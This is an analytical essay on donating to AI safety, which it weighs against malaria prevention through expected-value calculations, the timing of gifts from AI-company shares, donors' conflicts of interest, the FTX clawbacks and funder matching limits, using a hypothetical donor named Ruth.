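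A billion dollars would pay for about six grants the size of Resolution's. A donor who puts the danger at 1 per cent therefore has to ask whether six such organisations have a one-in-400 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Many people would readily say yes, though neither they nor someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 has data to support the answer.

The assumption that everyone dies matters as much as either guess. If the catastrophe killed 80 million people, 1 per cent of humanity, every figure in the table would be 100 times higher and malaria prevention would be the better choice in every case. A donor who also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction gets far lower figures. Malaria charities mostly save small children, who have more years left to live than the average person, but this changes the comparison much less.

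### Objections to giving at all

Even in the most favourable cell, a gift of $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in a million, a change too small for anyone ever to observe. Critics add that if a donor is allowed to multiply a tiny chance by billions of lives, almost any project with a story about saving the world will look cost-effective.

Defenders reply that the chance is tiny only because the gift is small next to the problem. A single vote very rarely decides a national election, but voting isn't irrational, because elections are real and votes decide them. This is a fair reply if the danger is 1 per cent or more and the field as a whole can reduce it. But voters know which candidate their vote helps, whereas a gift to AI safety can do harm. Some safety research also helps companies build more capable AI, and clumsy lobbying can set back a good law. Suppose a gift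 has a 60 per cent chance of reducing the danger and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount. The net benefit is then a fifth of what the donor hoped, so the cost per life saved rises from $1,250 to $6,250, which is more than malaria prevention costs. Doubt about whether a gift helps or harms seems a better reason to hold back than the small chance of making a difference.

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from well under 1 per cent to more than half, and it is hard to know how to combine them. If half the experts say 10 per cent and the other half say 0.1 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent. At that level of risk, if $1 billion removes 0.1 per cent of the danger, saving a life costs about $2,500. But a donor could average the orders of magnitude instead, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ this much, and get a risk of 1 per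 cent and a cost of $12,500 a life. Both methods are reasonable, and they lead to opposite decisions. A donor also needs to consider who made the estimates, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and their estimates will be high.

Forecasts about narrower questions are more useful because they give donors something more definite to debate than the end of the world. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. AI models reached some of those abilities within months. The fivefold rise is still an estimate of risk, not a count of epidemics.

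Some donors think that children dying now have a stronger claim than people who might die later. The usual reply is that an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive today. A 1 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, or more than 130 years of malaria deaths at the present rate. But that only shows that the problem is large, and the table already accounts for its size. A donor who gives more weight to certain deaths than to possible ones holds a moral view that no calculation can refute.

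Malaria prevention is also better funded than it was. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and is putting $212 million into a single bed-net grant for the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient also gives the Against Malaria Foundation the shares it receives when it invests in companies working on AI and biosecurity. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. So a donor who leaves AI safety because it has many other funders may find that funding for malaria prevention is growing too, partly through investments in AI companies.

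Another objection is that AI companies and governments should pay. The companies create the danger and have far more money than any charity. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund, estimates that spending on AI is 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety. At those ratios, moving 1 per cent of AI spending to safety would multiply the safety budget by 2 to 11.

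Companies and governments already support some AI safety work. In October Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a British government fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. Founders Pledge considers the European Union furthest ahead among governments, because the EU's AI Office was due in August to become the first regulator with binding powers over the most advanced AI.

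Advocacy and independent testing need donors even though AI companies and governments have plenty of money, because a company can't credibly audit itself and a government is unlikely to pay people to lobby it. The case for donations is weaker for research that makes AI products more reliable, which companies have their own reasons to fund. If a campaign costing a few million dollars has even a small chance of making the companies spend billions on safety, their wealth is a reason to fund the campaign.

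The last objection is that AI safety no longer lacks money. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, March 2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were making AI safety grants. The main funders expect to give about $1.85 billion this year, so those people would have to grant an average of $31 million to $62 million each. The number of grantmakers has probably grown, since Manifund now counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams alone. Even so, money can sit in an account for a year because nobody has time to investigate the grants.

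A shortage of grantmakers doesn't mean that every good project has money. A new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away this summer and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money, at an average of about $30,000 each. Funding another 58 at that average would have cost less than $2 million. Some of those applicants may have found money elsewhere, and reviewers can be too generous when someone else is paying. Even so, these figures are good evidence that small projects lacked money in the same year that Coefficient was approving grants of more than $100 million. The objection is strongest for a donor who plans to write a cheque to a large, well-known organisation without looking further.

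### Is climate giving still 20 times larger?

If climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, as Coefficient estimates, AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024. Published figures for that year add up to less than $250 million: $168 million from Coefficient, $41 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, less than $30 million from Longview and about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Other funders would have to double or triple that total to reach the implied range. Coefficient may have used a wider definition of AI safety, but the available figures suggest that climate philanthropy was more than 20 times as large in 2024.

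The gap has narrowed a great deal since then. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1 per cent of all giving in the world. Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks told the Packard Foundation that early signs suggest this giving held steady or grew in 2025. If it is at its 2024 level in 2026, climate receives six to ten times as much as AI safety's $1.85 billion. That total comes from Manifund's list and includes $1 billion from Coefficient. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, although Coefficient claims a larger figure for AI safety alone. If the true AI safety total is nearer $1.5 billion, climate receives eight to twelve times as much.

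The figure of 20 is therefore out of date. It was never a strong argument by itself, because a donor can't work out from it how much either cause ought to receive, and it leaves out what governments and businesses spend on both problems. The change over time is more useful. The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025, so their giving has more than tripled in a year. If each extra 1 per cent of spending does the same amount of good, a dollar given in 2026 achieves about 30 per cent of what it would have achieved in 2025. Real returns may fall more slowly, since the danger has also become easier to study and more people want to work on it. But a donor who chose AI safety two years ago because it was neglected should redo the calculation.

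### A donor with $1 million

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, has $10 million in shares of a newly listed AI company and has decided to give $1 million of it to AI safety. She could sell that much now, because her company, like Anthropic, let employees sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. But she expects the shares to rise and wonders whether to let the $1 million grow before giving it away.

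If she waits a year and the shares grow by 15 per cent, she will have $1.15 million. But a dollar may achieve less next year, because other donors have taken the best opportunities or a chance to influence a law has gone. If a dollar achieves 10 per cent less, her gift will do as much good as $1.035 million given today ($1.15 million × 0.90), so she gains a little by waiting. If it achieves 20 per cent less, her gift will do only as much good as $0.92 million given today, so she loses by waiting.

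In general, waiting pays only if

(1 + growth of the shares) × (1 − yearly fall in what a dollar achieves) is greater than 1.

The break-even fall is small even for a donor who expects excellent returns. With growth of 15 per cent, it is 1 − 1/1.15, or 13 per cent. With growth of 5 per cent, which might suit a cautious mix of investments, it is a little under 5 per cent.

The fall is much harder to estimate than the growth. One rough method is to use the growth in other people's spending. If each extra 1 per cent of spending does the same amount of good, then when the field's spending grows by 43 per cent a year, the good done by a donation of a given size falls by 30 per cent a year, since 1 divided by 1.43 is 0.70. On this assumption, Ruth should wait only if her shares will grow faster than the field's spending. Spending grew by more than 200 per cent in 2026. That rate is very unlikely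 to last long, but with so many Anthropic employees about to be able to sell their shares, 43 per cent a year for two years looks like a low estimate.

### If the shares crash

Ruth also has to consider that her shares may fall. Suppose she waits two years, with a 90 per cent chance that the shares grow by 15 per cent each year, turning $1 million into $1.32 million, and a 10 per cent chance that they end at a fifth of their value, leaving her with $200,000. On average she will have $1.21 million. If the amount a donated dollar achieves falls by 30 per cent a year, a dollar given in two years achieves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of what it achieves today. The $1.21 million is therefore worth about $0.59 million given now.

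The whole Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, and many single companies did worse, so a loss of four-fifths is possible. Anthropic's share price moved quickly on its first day of trading. The shares opened more than 30 per cent above the listing price of $83, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, then lost much of the gain as the Nasdaq dropped 2.3 per cent. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a close of just over $97. At that price the founders' pledge was worth about $131 billion, $19 billion more than at the listing price. That increase is about ten times what the main funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

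Many of the field's donors own the same kind of shares as Ruth, so their wealth will tend to rise and fall with hers. If AI shares soar, she will have more money, but so will Anthropic's employees, and the good projects will quickly get the funding they need. If the shares crash, charities will badly need money when she has little to give. Suppose a dollar in two years achieves 44 per cent of what it does now if the shares have risen, and 94 per cent if they have crashed. The average is still 49 per cent, but the value of waiting drops from $0.59 million to $0.54 million, because she has the most to give when each dollar achieves the least.

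One argument for waiting is that AI shares are likely to do best if AI advances fast, which may also be when the world most needs safety work. A donor who holds them would then be richest when the danger is greatest, much as fire insurance pays out after a fire. Investors who care about a cause call this mission hedging. It would justify Ruth's wait only if a dollar given after the shares had risen achieved at least 82 per cent of what it achieves today. That seems unlikely, because if AI advances that fast there may be little time left to hire researchers or pass laws, and many other rich people will be trying to do the same.

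Ruth can avoid most of the danger of a crash without choosing a charity. If she moves the shares into a donor-advised fund and the fund sells them, her million no longer depends on one company, though she can never use it for a political campaign. If the money grows by 5 per cent a year instead of 15, it would be worth $0.54 million after two years, assuming the same 30 per cent annual fall. She gives up a little on average but no longer risks losing $800,000. Keeping the shares and postponing the gift are separate choices, although many people make them together.

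### The case for haste

People who urge donors to give now think that a yearly fall of 30 per cent is, if anything, too low an estimate. New organisations need time to hire staff and earn the trust of officials, and more money later can't make up for that time. Someone who starts learning about AI safety in 2027 may do little useful research before 2028 or 2029. American politicians are also settling their positions on AI before the 2028 elections, and they are usually easier to influence before they have announced a position.

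They also argue that early donors will influence what much larger funders pay for. A new foundation with billions of dollars will at first choose among organisations that already exist. If Ruth gives $100,000 to start a testing group this year, and a foundation gives the group $5 million in 2028, her gift will have helped make the larger grant possible. By its own count, Halcyon Futures has helped launch 30 new organisations, which have since raised $500 million. Some of the founders would have found their first money elsewhere, but the figures suggest that a small early grant can lead to much larger ones.

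Many of those who make this case work in AI safety and would benefit if donors hurried. Their argument that individuals must support new projects, because big funders are too slow and cautious, has also become weaker during 2026. Coefficient takes up to three months to decide on applications to its open calls, but it has also started Project Tailwind, which offers new organisations $200,000 or more. BlueDot Impact now gives grants of up to $20,000 and takes five days on average to decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 people who can approve quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million. Ruth's early money would still be useful, though new projects would now have more places to find it.

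The behaviour of the largest funder is better evidence for haste. In principle, a foundation that can choose when to spend should shift money to the years when it achieves more. Coefficient has roughly tripled its AI safety commitments in a year, which suggests it thinks money is worth more now than later. It explained its sudden increase in funding for GiveWell by citing "our growing expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and other funders". That explanation was about global health, but the reasoning applies at least as well to AI safety, where much of the expected money will come from people who already care about the subject.

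An employee whose shares are still under lock-up can sometimes act early through a swap. Another donor gives to AI safety now, and the employee promises to give the same amount later to a cause the other donor prefers. The other donor has to trust the employee and accept the risk that the shares fall before the employee can pay.

### The case for patience

The best reason to wait is that Ruth may make a much better choice later. If two years of learning let her find charities that do twice as much good per dollar, her $0.59 million would be worth $1.19 million, and waiting would do more good than giving now. To break even, she would need to find charities about 70 per cent better than those she would choose today. That isn't absurd for someone who knows nothing about the charities yet, because the best ones may well be several times as good as an average one.

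She doesn't need two years for this, though. Leaving aside the chance of a crash, waiting one year at the same rates reduces $1 million to the equivalent of $805,000, so her choice has to improve by only 24 per cent to make up the loss, or 11 per cent if she waits six months. A beginner could easily gain that much from a few months of reading and talking to people who have made grants, but a second year of study would probably teach her much less. She could also learn by giving $200,000 to a few groups now, hearing from them over the year, and using what she learned to decide where to give the remaining $800,000.

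Even if Ruth does nothing, in a year everyone will know more about which laws have passed, which research has failed and how fast AI is advancing. Some people in the field also expect AI systems to do much of the safety research before long. If so, a donor could turn money into research by paying for computing power, and a dollar might achieve more later than it does now, which would reverse the usual calculation. But that depends on those systems being good enough to help and safe enough to trust, and on there still being time to use the results.

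Crowding by other donors is usually a reason to give soon, but it can also be a reason to wait. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible funding shock and models how much of Ransohoff's $370 billion could reach AI safety once donors can sell their shares and have chosen their causes. Suppose the shock comes in the summer of 2027, when the last of Anthropic's lock-up ends. A charity that Ruth funds this winter might have received the same money from someone else six months later, in which case her gift only makes the money arrive sooner. If she waits until 2029, she can look for what the new donors missed or have stopped supporting. Waiting works only if their giving has slowed by then and the charities still have time to use her money.

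There may also be too few good projects for so much money. If so, grantmakers will start to fund weaker ones, and a donor who waits will avoid paying for them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round and recommended $63 million, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors pool their evaluations, expected its first round to total $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. These totals suggest that evaluators found more projects worth funding than expected, but both rounds also had more money available than planned, and evaluators with more to spend tend to judge more projects worth funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round also suffered from confusion and delays, and some applications that its evaluators had recommended got no money through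 it.

Some people who lived through the FTX collapse give a different warning, because they remember colleagues who left paid jobs to start AI safety groups, relying on FTX's money, and then lost that funding. A crash in AI shares could do the same to a larger field. Ruth could sell some shares now and keep the cash for charities that lose their funding, but one donor with $1 million can't replace billions. The charities she supports can protect themselves better by keeping a year's costs in the bank, and a gift made before a crash would help them do that.

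On the numbers here, Ruth should sell the million's worth of shares now, give part of the money this winter and set a date next summer for giving the rest. To justify keeping the whole million for two years, she would need to be unusually sure that she will learn a lot or that AI safety will become short of money again. A donor who thinks that a dollar loses only 5 per cent of its effect each year could reasonably hold shares for some time.

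## How a donor's identity and source of wealth affect the recipient

Bed nets stop mosquitoes just as well if Ruth pays for them as if anyone else does. The donor's identity matters more to a group that advises legislators on AI, because a legislator who dislikes its advice can ask who paid for it. Ruth also works for an AI company and will still own $9 million of its shares after her gift, so some charities that test or criticise AI companies would refuse her money.

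### Why policy groups need the right donors

When Coefficient Giving appealed for more funders in October 2025, it wrote that right-of-centre groups benefit from funders who are recognisably right of centre, and that groups working on European policy benefit from recognisably European ones. It added that some conservative groups might do influential work on AI but not suit Good Ventures. Moskovitz and Tuna gave about $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump, which gives Republican officials a reason to distrust a think tank that depends on their money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in early 2025 that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, as well as many think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear controlled by an American donor.

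A gift from the wrong donor can do more harm than good. Suppose a conservative think tank spends $2 million a year on AI policy, and a donor whom Republicans dislike offers it $200,000. The think tank can then produce 10 per cent more research. But if one in eleven of the officials who read its work stop trusting it, the gain disappears, and if one in five stop, the think tank has about 12 per cent less influence. The same $200,000 from a Republican businessman would drive away no readers and might attract some. Nobody seems to have measured how many readers a think tank loses because of who funds it.

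Coefficient responds by advising other donors on their own policy gifts instead of pooling everyone's money in one fund. A European group can then list a European funder, but Coefficient still chose the group. Hostile researchers have noticed this, and the Bull Moose Project's total of $5.9 billion covered a whole network around Coefficient. A donor who wants to make a policy group more independent needs their own reasons for choosing it.

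Weiss-Blatt and Sacks attacked AI safety groups by pointing to their funders, a kind of attack that doesn't require finding a mistake in anyone's research. Critics call people who expect a catastrophe "doomers", and Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get regulation that suits it. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as the companies. He accepted that effective altruism has a lot of baggage, but said many of his staff come from outside it. He also argued that philanthropy should fund AI safeguards because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

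Berger's last argument is his best, because it holds whatever one thinks of the donors. His claim about personal stakes is less convincing. Anthropic's executives like Coefficient, according to Smith, and Coefficient may soon be advising many of the company's newly rich employees.

### How AI shares could bias a donor

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to support a campaign for a strict AI law that would lower the value of her company by 10 per cent. She would lose $900,000 on her remaining shares, almost as much as her whole gift to AI safety. She may support the campaign anyway, but she has a strong reason to find fault with it.

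Donors can have this conflict even over money they plan to give away. A founder who has promised 80 per cent of their shares to charity still wants a high share price, because it means more money for the causes they support. They may sincerely believe that whatever is good for the company is good for the world.

Critics expect this to show first in which charities get money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that Anthropic's employees will favour evaluation, alignment research and pragmatic policy work, and that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI will get little. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

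Coefficient may simply think protests are ineffective, or Good Ventures may not want the controversy. Good Ventures also stopped funding MIRI and the discussion site LessWrong. Todd attributed this to their links with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. A good test would compare how funders with and without shares in AI companies treat the same applicants, but funders rarely publish the applications they reject.

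Charities might also censor themselves. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version of the policy, has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic shares could still worry that a critical report would reduce its future donations.

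People also move between the funders and the AI companies, so a grantmaker who may want a job at one of those companies later has a reason not to annoy it now. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy from 2019, left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Jacob Trefethen went from Coefficient to the OpenAI Foundation, where he leads work on using AI against disease. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company and think the work there would do about as much good.

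Defenders of these moves say that safety-minded people can do a lot of good inside the companies, and that a funder needs staff who understand the technology. Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the conflict of interest. There seems to be no public case of a funder refusing a grant, or a charity softening a report, to protect the value of AI shares. The incentives are easy to see and probably have some effect, but nobody knows how large it is.

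A subtler problem is that donors, grantmakers and charity staff often already agree with each other. Many came to AI safety through effective altruism and share its view of which dangers matter, so a charity could refuse all money from Anthropic and still overlook the same things as Anthropic's employees.

### Tallinn's defence of his Anthropic investment

Like Moskovitz, Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Critics often ask him why he invests in AI if he thinks it is so dangerous. In a public exchange with one of them, he said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that Anthropic would have found investors without him, because well-known founders have no trouble raising money. He also gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving matters most if AI advances quickly.

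Tallinn conceded that the criticism is fair if everyone who reasons as he does is making the same choice, since together they might have made a difference that he couldn't make alone. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who cared about safety helped Anthropic recruit at the start. He hesitated at the time for fear of seeming to approve of the company, but he still can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

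His argument about other investors is persuasive about his money but weaker about his endorsement, because an ordinary venture capitalist couldn't have reassured recruits who were worried about safety. The argument also doesn't remove his conflict of interest, since he gains when Anthropic's value rises even if his investment didn't speed up AI at all. His critic warned that investing in a company makes it socially harder to speak out against it later, and suggested that he publish his concerns before investing.

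Tallinn's grants are better evidence in his favour than his arguments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost AI companies a great deal. The critic thought these proposals too soft to put real pressure on the companies, but an investor who wanted only to protect his shares would be unlikely to fund work on an off-switch.

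### What donors and charities do about conflicts

The simplest safeguard is to give up the shares, as Moskovitz and Tuna did when they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit. The stake was worth $500 million, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple wanted to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. The couple haven't disclosed which non-profit received the stake.

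The transfer deals with the suspicion that they fund AI safety to enrich themselves, but their philanthropy still benefits when Anthropic does well. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, about an eighth of its value at the listing. If the $500 million dates from that autumn and the non-profit has kept every share, the stake might be worth about $4 billion, less some dilution from new shares. That would be four times Coefficient's expected AI safety grants in 2026. Outsiders can't check whether the non-profit has sold any shares, because they don't know its name.

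Grantmakers with a personal connection can disclose it or, better, take no part in the decision (recusal). Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote that he often opened meetings by mentioning his wife's position there. Berger discloses in a footnote to his letter that his wife joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in December 2025. Coefficient has funded MATS since 2019. The disclosure is useful, but Berger doesn't mention whether he takes part in decisions about MATS. Recusal works well for a marriage or a former job, but badly when most of the people who could take over the decision have friends at the same company.

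Charities can also refuse the money. METR told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually much stricter in practice, and had turned down donations to stay impartial and be seen as impartial. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses money from the most advanced AI developers and, at present, from their employees. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees. Transformer is not a neutral source, since Tarbell publishes it and Coefficient is its main funder, but it disclosed both facts.

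If METR turns down $1 million from Ruth, it has to find the money elsewhere or do $1 million less work. That may well be worth it, because METR's work is only valuable if people believe its test results. A charity that teaches introductory courses has much less to lose by accepting the money.

Lists of donors help outsiders judge for themselves, but most leave out the amounts. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, which does safety research. One is the AI Safety Fund, backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Readers can't tell from the list whether the fund gave a few thousand dollars or several million. The list also includes Coefficient and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Coefficient has funded heavily, so FAR.AI's supporters may be less independent of each other than they look.

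Ruth would do better to tell the charity where she works before she offers anything. She could stay anonymous, since American charities don't have to publish their donors' names and a donor-advised fund can hide hers even from the charity. But a charity that doesn't know who she is can't apply its conflict-of-interest policy, and if a journalist finds out later, the secrecy will look worse than the gift.

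### What happened to FTX's grantees

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund resigned within days and warned that many of the grants they had promised would probably never arrive. Some grantees learned they might also have to return money they had already received.

American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company recover gifts the company made in the two years before it failed, if it was already insolvent at the time. A charity can face this kind of recovery, called a clawback, even if it did nothing wrong. Because the charity gave the company nothing of value in return, the company's creditors can have a better claim to the money.

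Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, volunteered to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In October 2023 the estate went to court for information about $6.5 million that FTX had given the Center for AI Safety.

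When a major donor collapses, a charity can lose future income and also face a clawback of money it has already spent. For example, a charity that spends $1 million a year and got half of it from FTX would need another $500,000 to replace the lost income, and might also have to return the $500,000 it had already spent on salaries. Its remaining donors would then have to triple their giving that year, from $500,000 to $1.5 million, to keep it the same size, and few charities have donors who can do that at short notice.

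FTX's own investment in AI did well. It put $500 million into Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers.

Gifts of Anthropic shares should be safer. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back money from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. That seems right for an employee like Ruth, who acquired her shares honestly and isn't about to go bankrupt. After a collapse, the charity could keep what she had given, but it might not receive another gift.

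A charity can lose its main funder because the funder changes its mind about which work to pay for, even without any fraud or crash. MIRI and the think tanks that Good Ventures dropped lost support this way. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the head of the wild-animal charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he sees a large role for mid-sized donors.

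Having many donors doesn't fully protect a charity's income if they all own the same shares. A charity with 200 donors at Anthropic can withstand one of them losing interest, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would make all 200 poorer at once. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' own valuations. If so, watchdogs could lose their funding just when a struggling company is most tempted to cut corners on safety.

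### Limits on one funder's share

Many charities try to protect themselves by limiting how much of their money comes from any one funder. The limit also affects what a smaller donor can achieve.

Let s be the largest share of its budget that a charity will accept from Good Ventures. If other donors give it D dollars and Good Ventures gives G, then G can be at most s × (G + D). Rearranging this gives

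G ≤ D × s/(1 − s).

Each extra dollar from another donor therefore lets Good Ventures give up to s/(1 − s) dollars more. That is $1 if the limit is one half, $0.67 if it is 40 per cent, and $0.50 if it is one third. Coefficient doesn't give its grantees' exact limits, so the match is approximate. It has also occasionally offered formal matches of $1 for $1 to encourage grantees to find other donors.

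The extra money comes only if the charity has already reached its limit, could use more and is one that Good Ventures wants to fund further. Todd estimated in early 2025 that many AI safety organisations received about 80 per cent of their budget from Good Ventures. A charity that gets $800,000 of its $1 million this way, and wants to reduce that share to half, needs another $600,000 from other donors before it has room for more money from Good Ventures. Until then, gifts from other donors make it more independent but don't bring in any extra Good Ventures funding.

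Even when the match is real, it isn't free money. Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else, namely its marginal grant, the least valuable one it is still willing to make. If a dollar at the charity does v times as much good as a dollar of that marginal grant, and an outside dollar unlocks m dollars, then the outside dollar achieves

v + m × (v − 1)

times as much as a dollar of the marginal grant. The table gives the result for three charities.

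| Value of a dollar at the charity (v) | No match | 40 per cent limit | 50 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the marginal grant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 times | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |

The match adds nothing if the charity is only as good as the marginal grant, because Good Ventures' dollar moves between two equally good uses. If the charity is three times as good, a 50 per cent limit raises the value of the outside dollar from 3 to 5. A donor who hears about a match should therefore first ask how good the charity is.

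### Are outside gifts two to five times as good?

Coefficient's claim that outside gifts can be two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant matches the last column of the table. Charities 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant, with a full match, would produce that range. Other assumptions could produce it too, and Coefficient stated the figure as a belief without showing a calculation.

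It gave four reasons for the figure, but only two support it. One was that AI safety as a whole has too little money, but that would make Good Ventures' marginal grant very valuable too, so it doesn't show that an outside gift is better. Another was that new funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots. That is a good argument for independent donors, but not for following Coefficient's recommendations, because it can't recommend gifts it has overlooked. The two reasons that do support the figure are that Good Ventures declines some excellent grants and that some charities need money from somebody else.

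Berger writes in his letter that Coefficient has tried to make an extra dollar do about the same amount of good wherever it goes. If Good Ventures were free to make a gift five times as good as its marginal grant, Coefficient should already have recommended it. Large multiples should therefore be rare, except where something prevents Good Ventures from giving more. The multiples compare a gift with the weakest grant that Good Ventures makes, so a gift twice as good as that may still be worse than its average grant.

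Growth in 2026 has changed the comparison. On the first section's figures, AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving rise from $400 million to $1 billion, and everyone else's from about $140 million to about $750 million. Suppose again that each extra 1 per cent of spending does the same amount of good, this time separately for Coefficient's grants and for everyone else's. Then a marginal dollar does 40 per cent as much good as last year if it comes from Coefficient, and about 19 per cent as much if it comes from anyone else. The range of 2 to 5 shrinks to roughly 1 to 2.4. Without the OpenAI Foundation, whose money many watchdogs might refuse, the range is about 1.4 to 3.6.

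The multiple could also have gone up. A conservative policy group that none of the new money has reached can use a gift as well as it could last year, while Good Ventures' marginal grant has become less valuable. On the same assumption, a gift that was twice as good as the marginal grant is now five times as good, even though the gift itself does no more good than before.

The claim was plausible for some gifts in October 2025, but nobody should apply it to AI safety donations in general a year later. It also depends on who is giving. A Republican donor may be able to do five times as much good as Good Ventures by supporting a conservative think tank, while the same gift from Ruth might only give the think tank's opponents a reason to criticize its link to an AI company. If Coefficient recommends a charity to her, she should ask why Good Ventures isn't funding it fully. If the reason is that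 the charity needs donors with no ties to the AI industry, she should give to a different one.

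## Choosing a fund, an adviser or one's own judgement

Ruth has a full-time job and doesn't know the charities, so she has to decide how much of the choice to leave to others. If she gives to a fund, its managers will make every decision, whereas picking the charities herself means doing all the work. There are also several options in between that let her share the work.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from many donors, and its managers choose the grants, so each donor only has to make one payment. *Donation guide* (2025), which advises people giving up to $1,000, suggests a fund for anyone with less than an hour to spare, but funds also take much larger gifts.

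The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) explains how it decides on grants in *Our grantmaking process*. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check matters such as charity law, and almost every approved grant passes.

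If three managers score a proposal 4, 3 and 1, the average is 2.67, so it passes at a threshold of 2.5 and fails at 3. A more unusual proposal that one manager loves and two find merely harmless might score 5, 1 and 1, which averages 2.33 and fails at both thresholds. Negative scores are useful because a bad AI safety grant can do harm. But averaging works against proposals that divide the managers, even though the fund says it wants to back long shots. It has backed some. While working for the Long-Term Future Fund, its team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted that videos were worth funding.

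A donor who gives through a fund gives up control of where the money goes, and usually learns what it bought only if the fund publishes its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, is in transition and may pay late. Before giving to any fund, Ruth should ask how much money it already has, how long its last ten grants took and whether its running costs come out of donations.

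### Advisers

An adviser finds and checks the grants, but the donor approves each one. In early 2025 Longview Philanthropy opened its AI recommendations to people giving more than $100,000 a year. The service is for people who already accept the case for AI safety. After an introductory call, Longview suggests grants that suit the donor's country and industry. The donor can then fund some of them or give to Longview's private Frontier AI Fund, which had raised $8.6 million by then. Donors giving more than $1 million a year also get teaching, introductions to experts, checks on charities and a later assessment of results. Ruth's single million falls just short of that threshold, and she would be further below it if she spread the money over two years. Longview also has a public fund for smaller donors.

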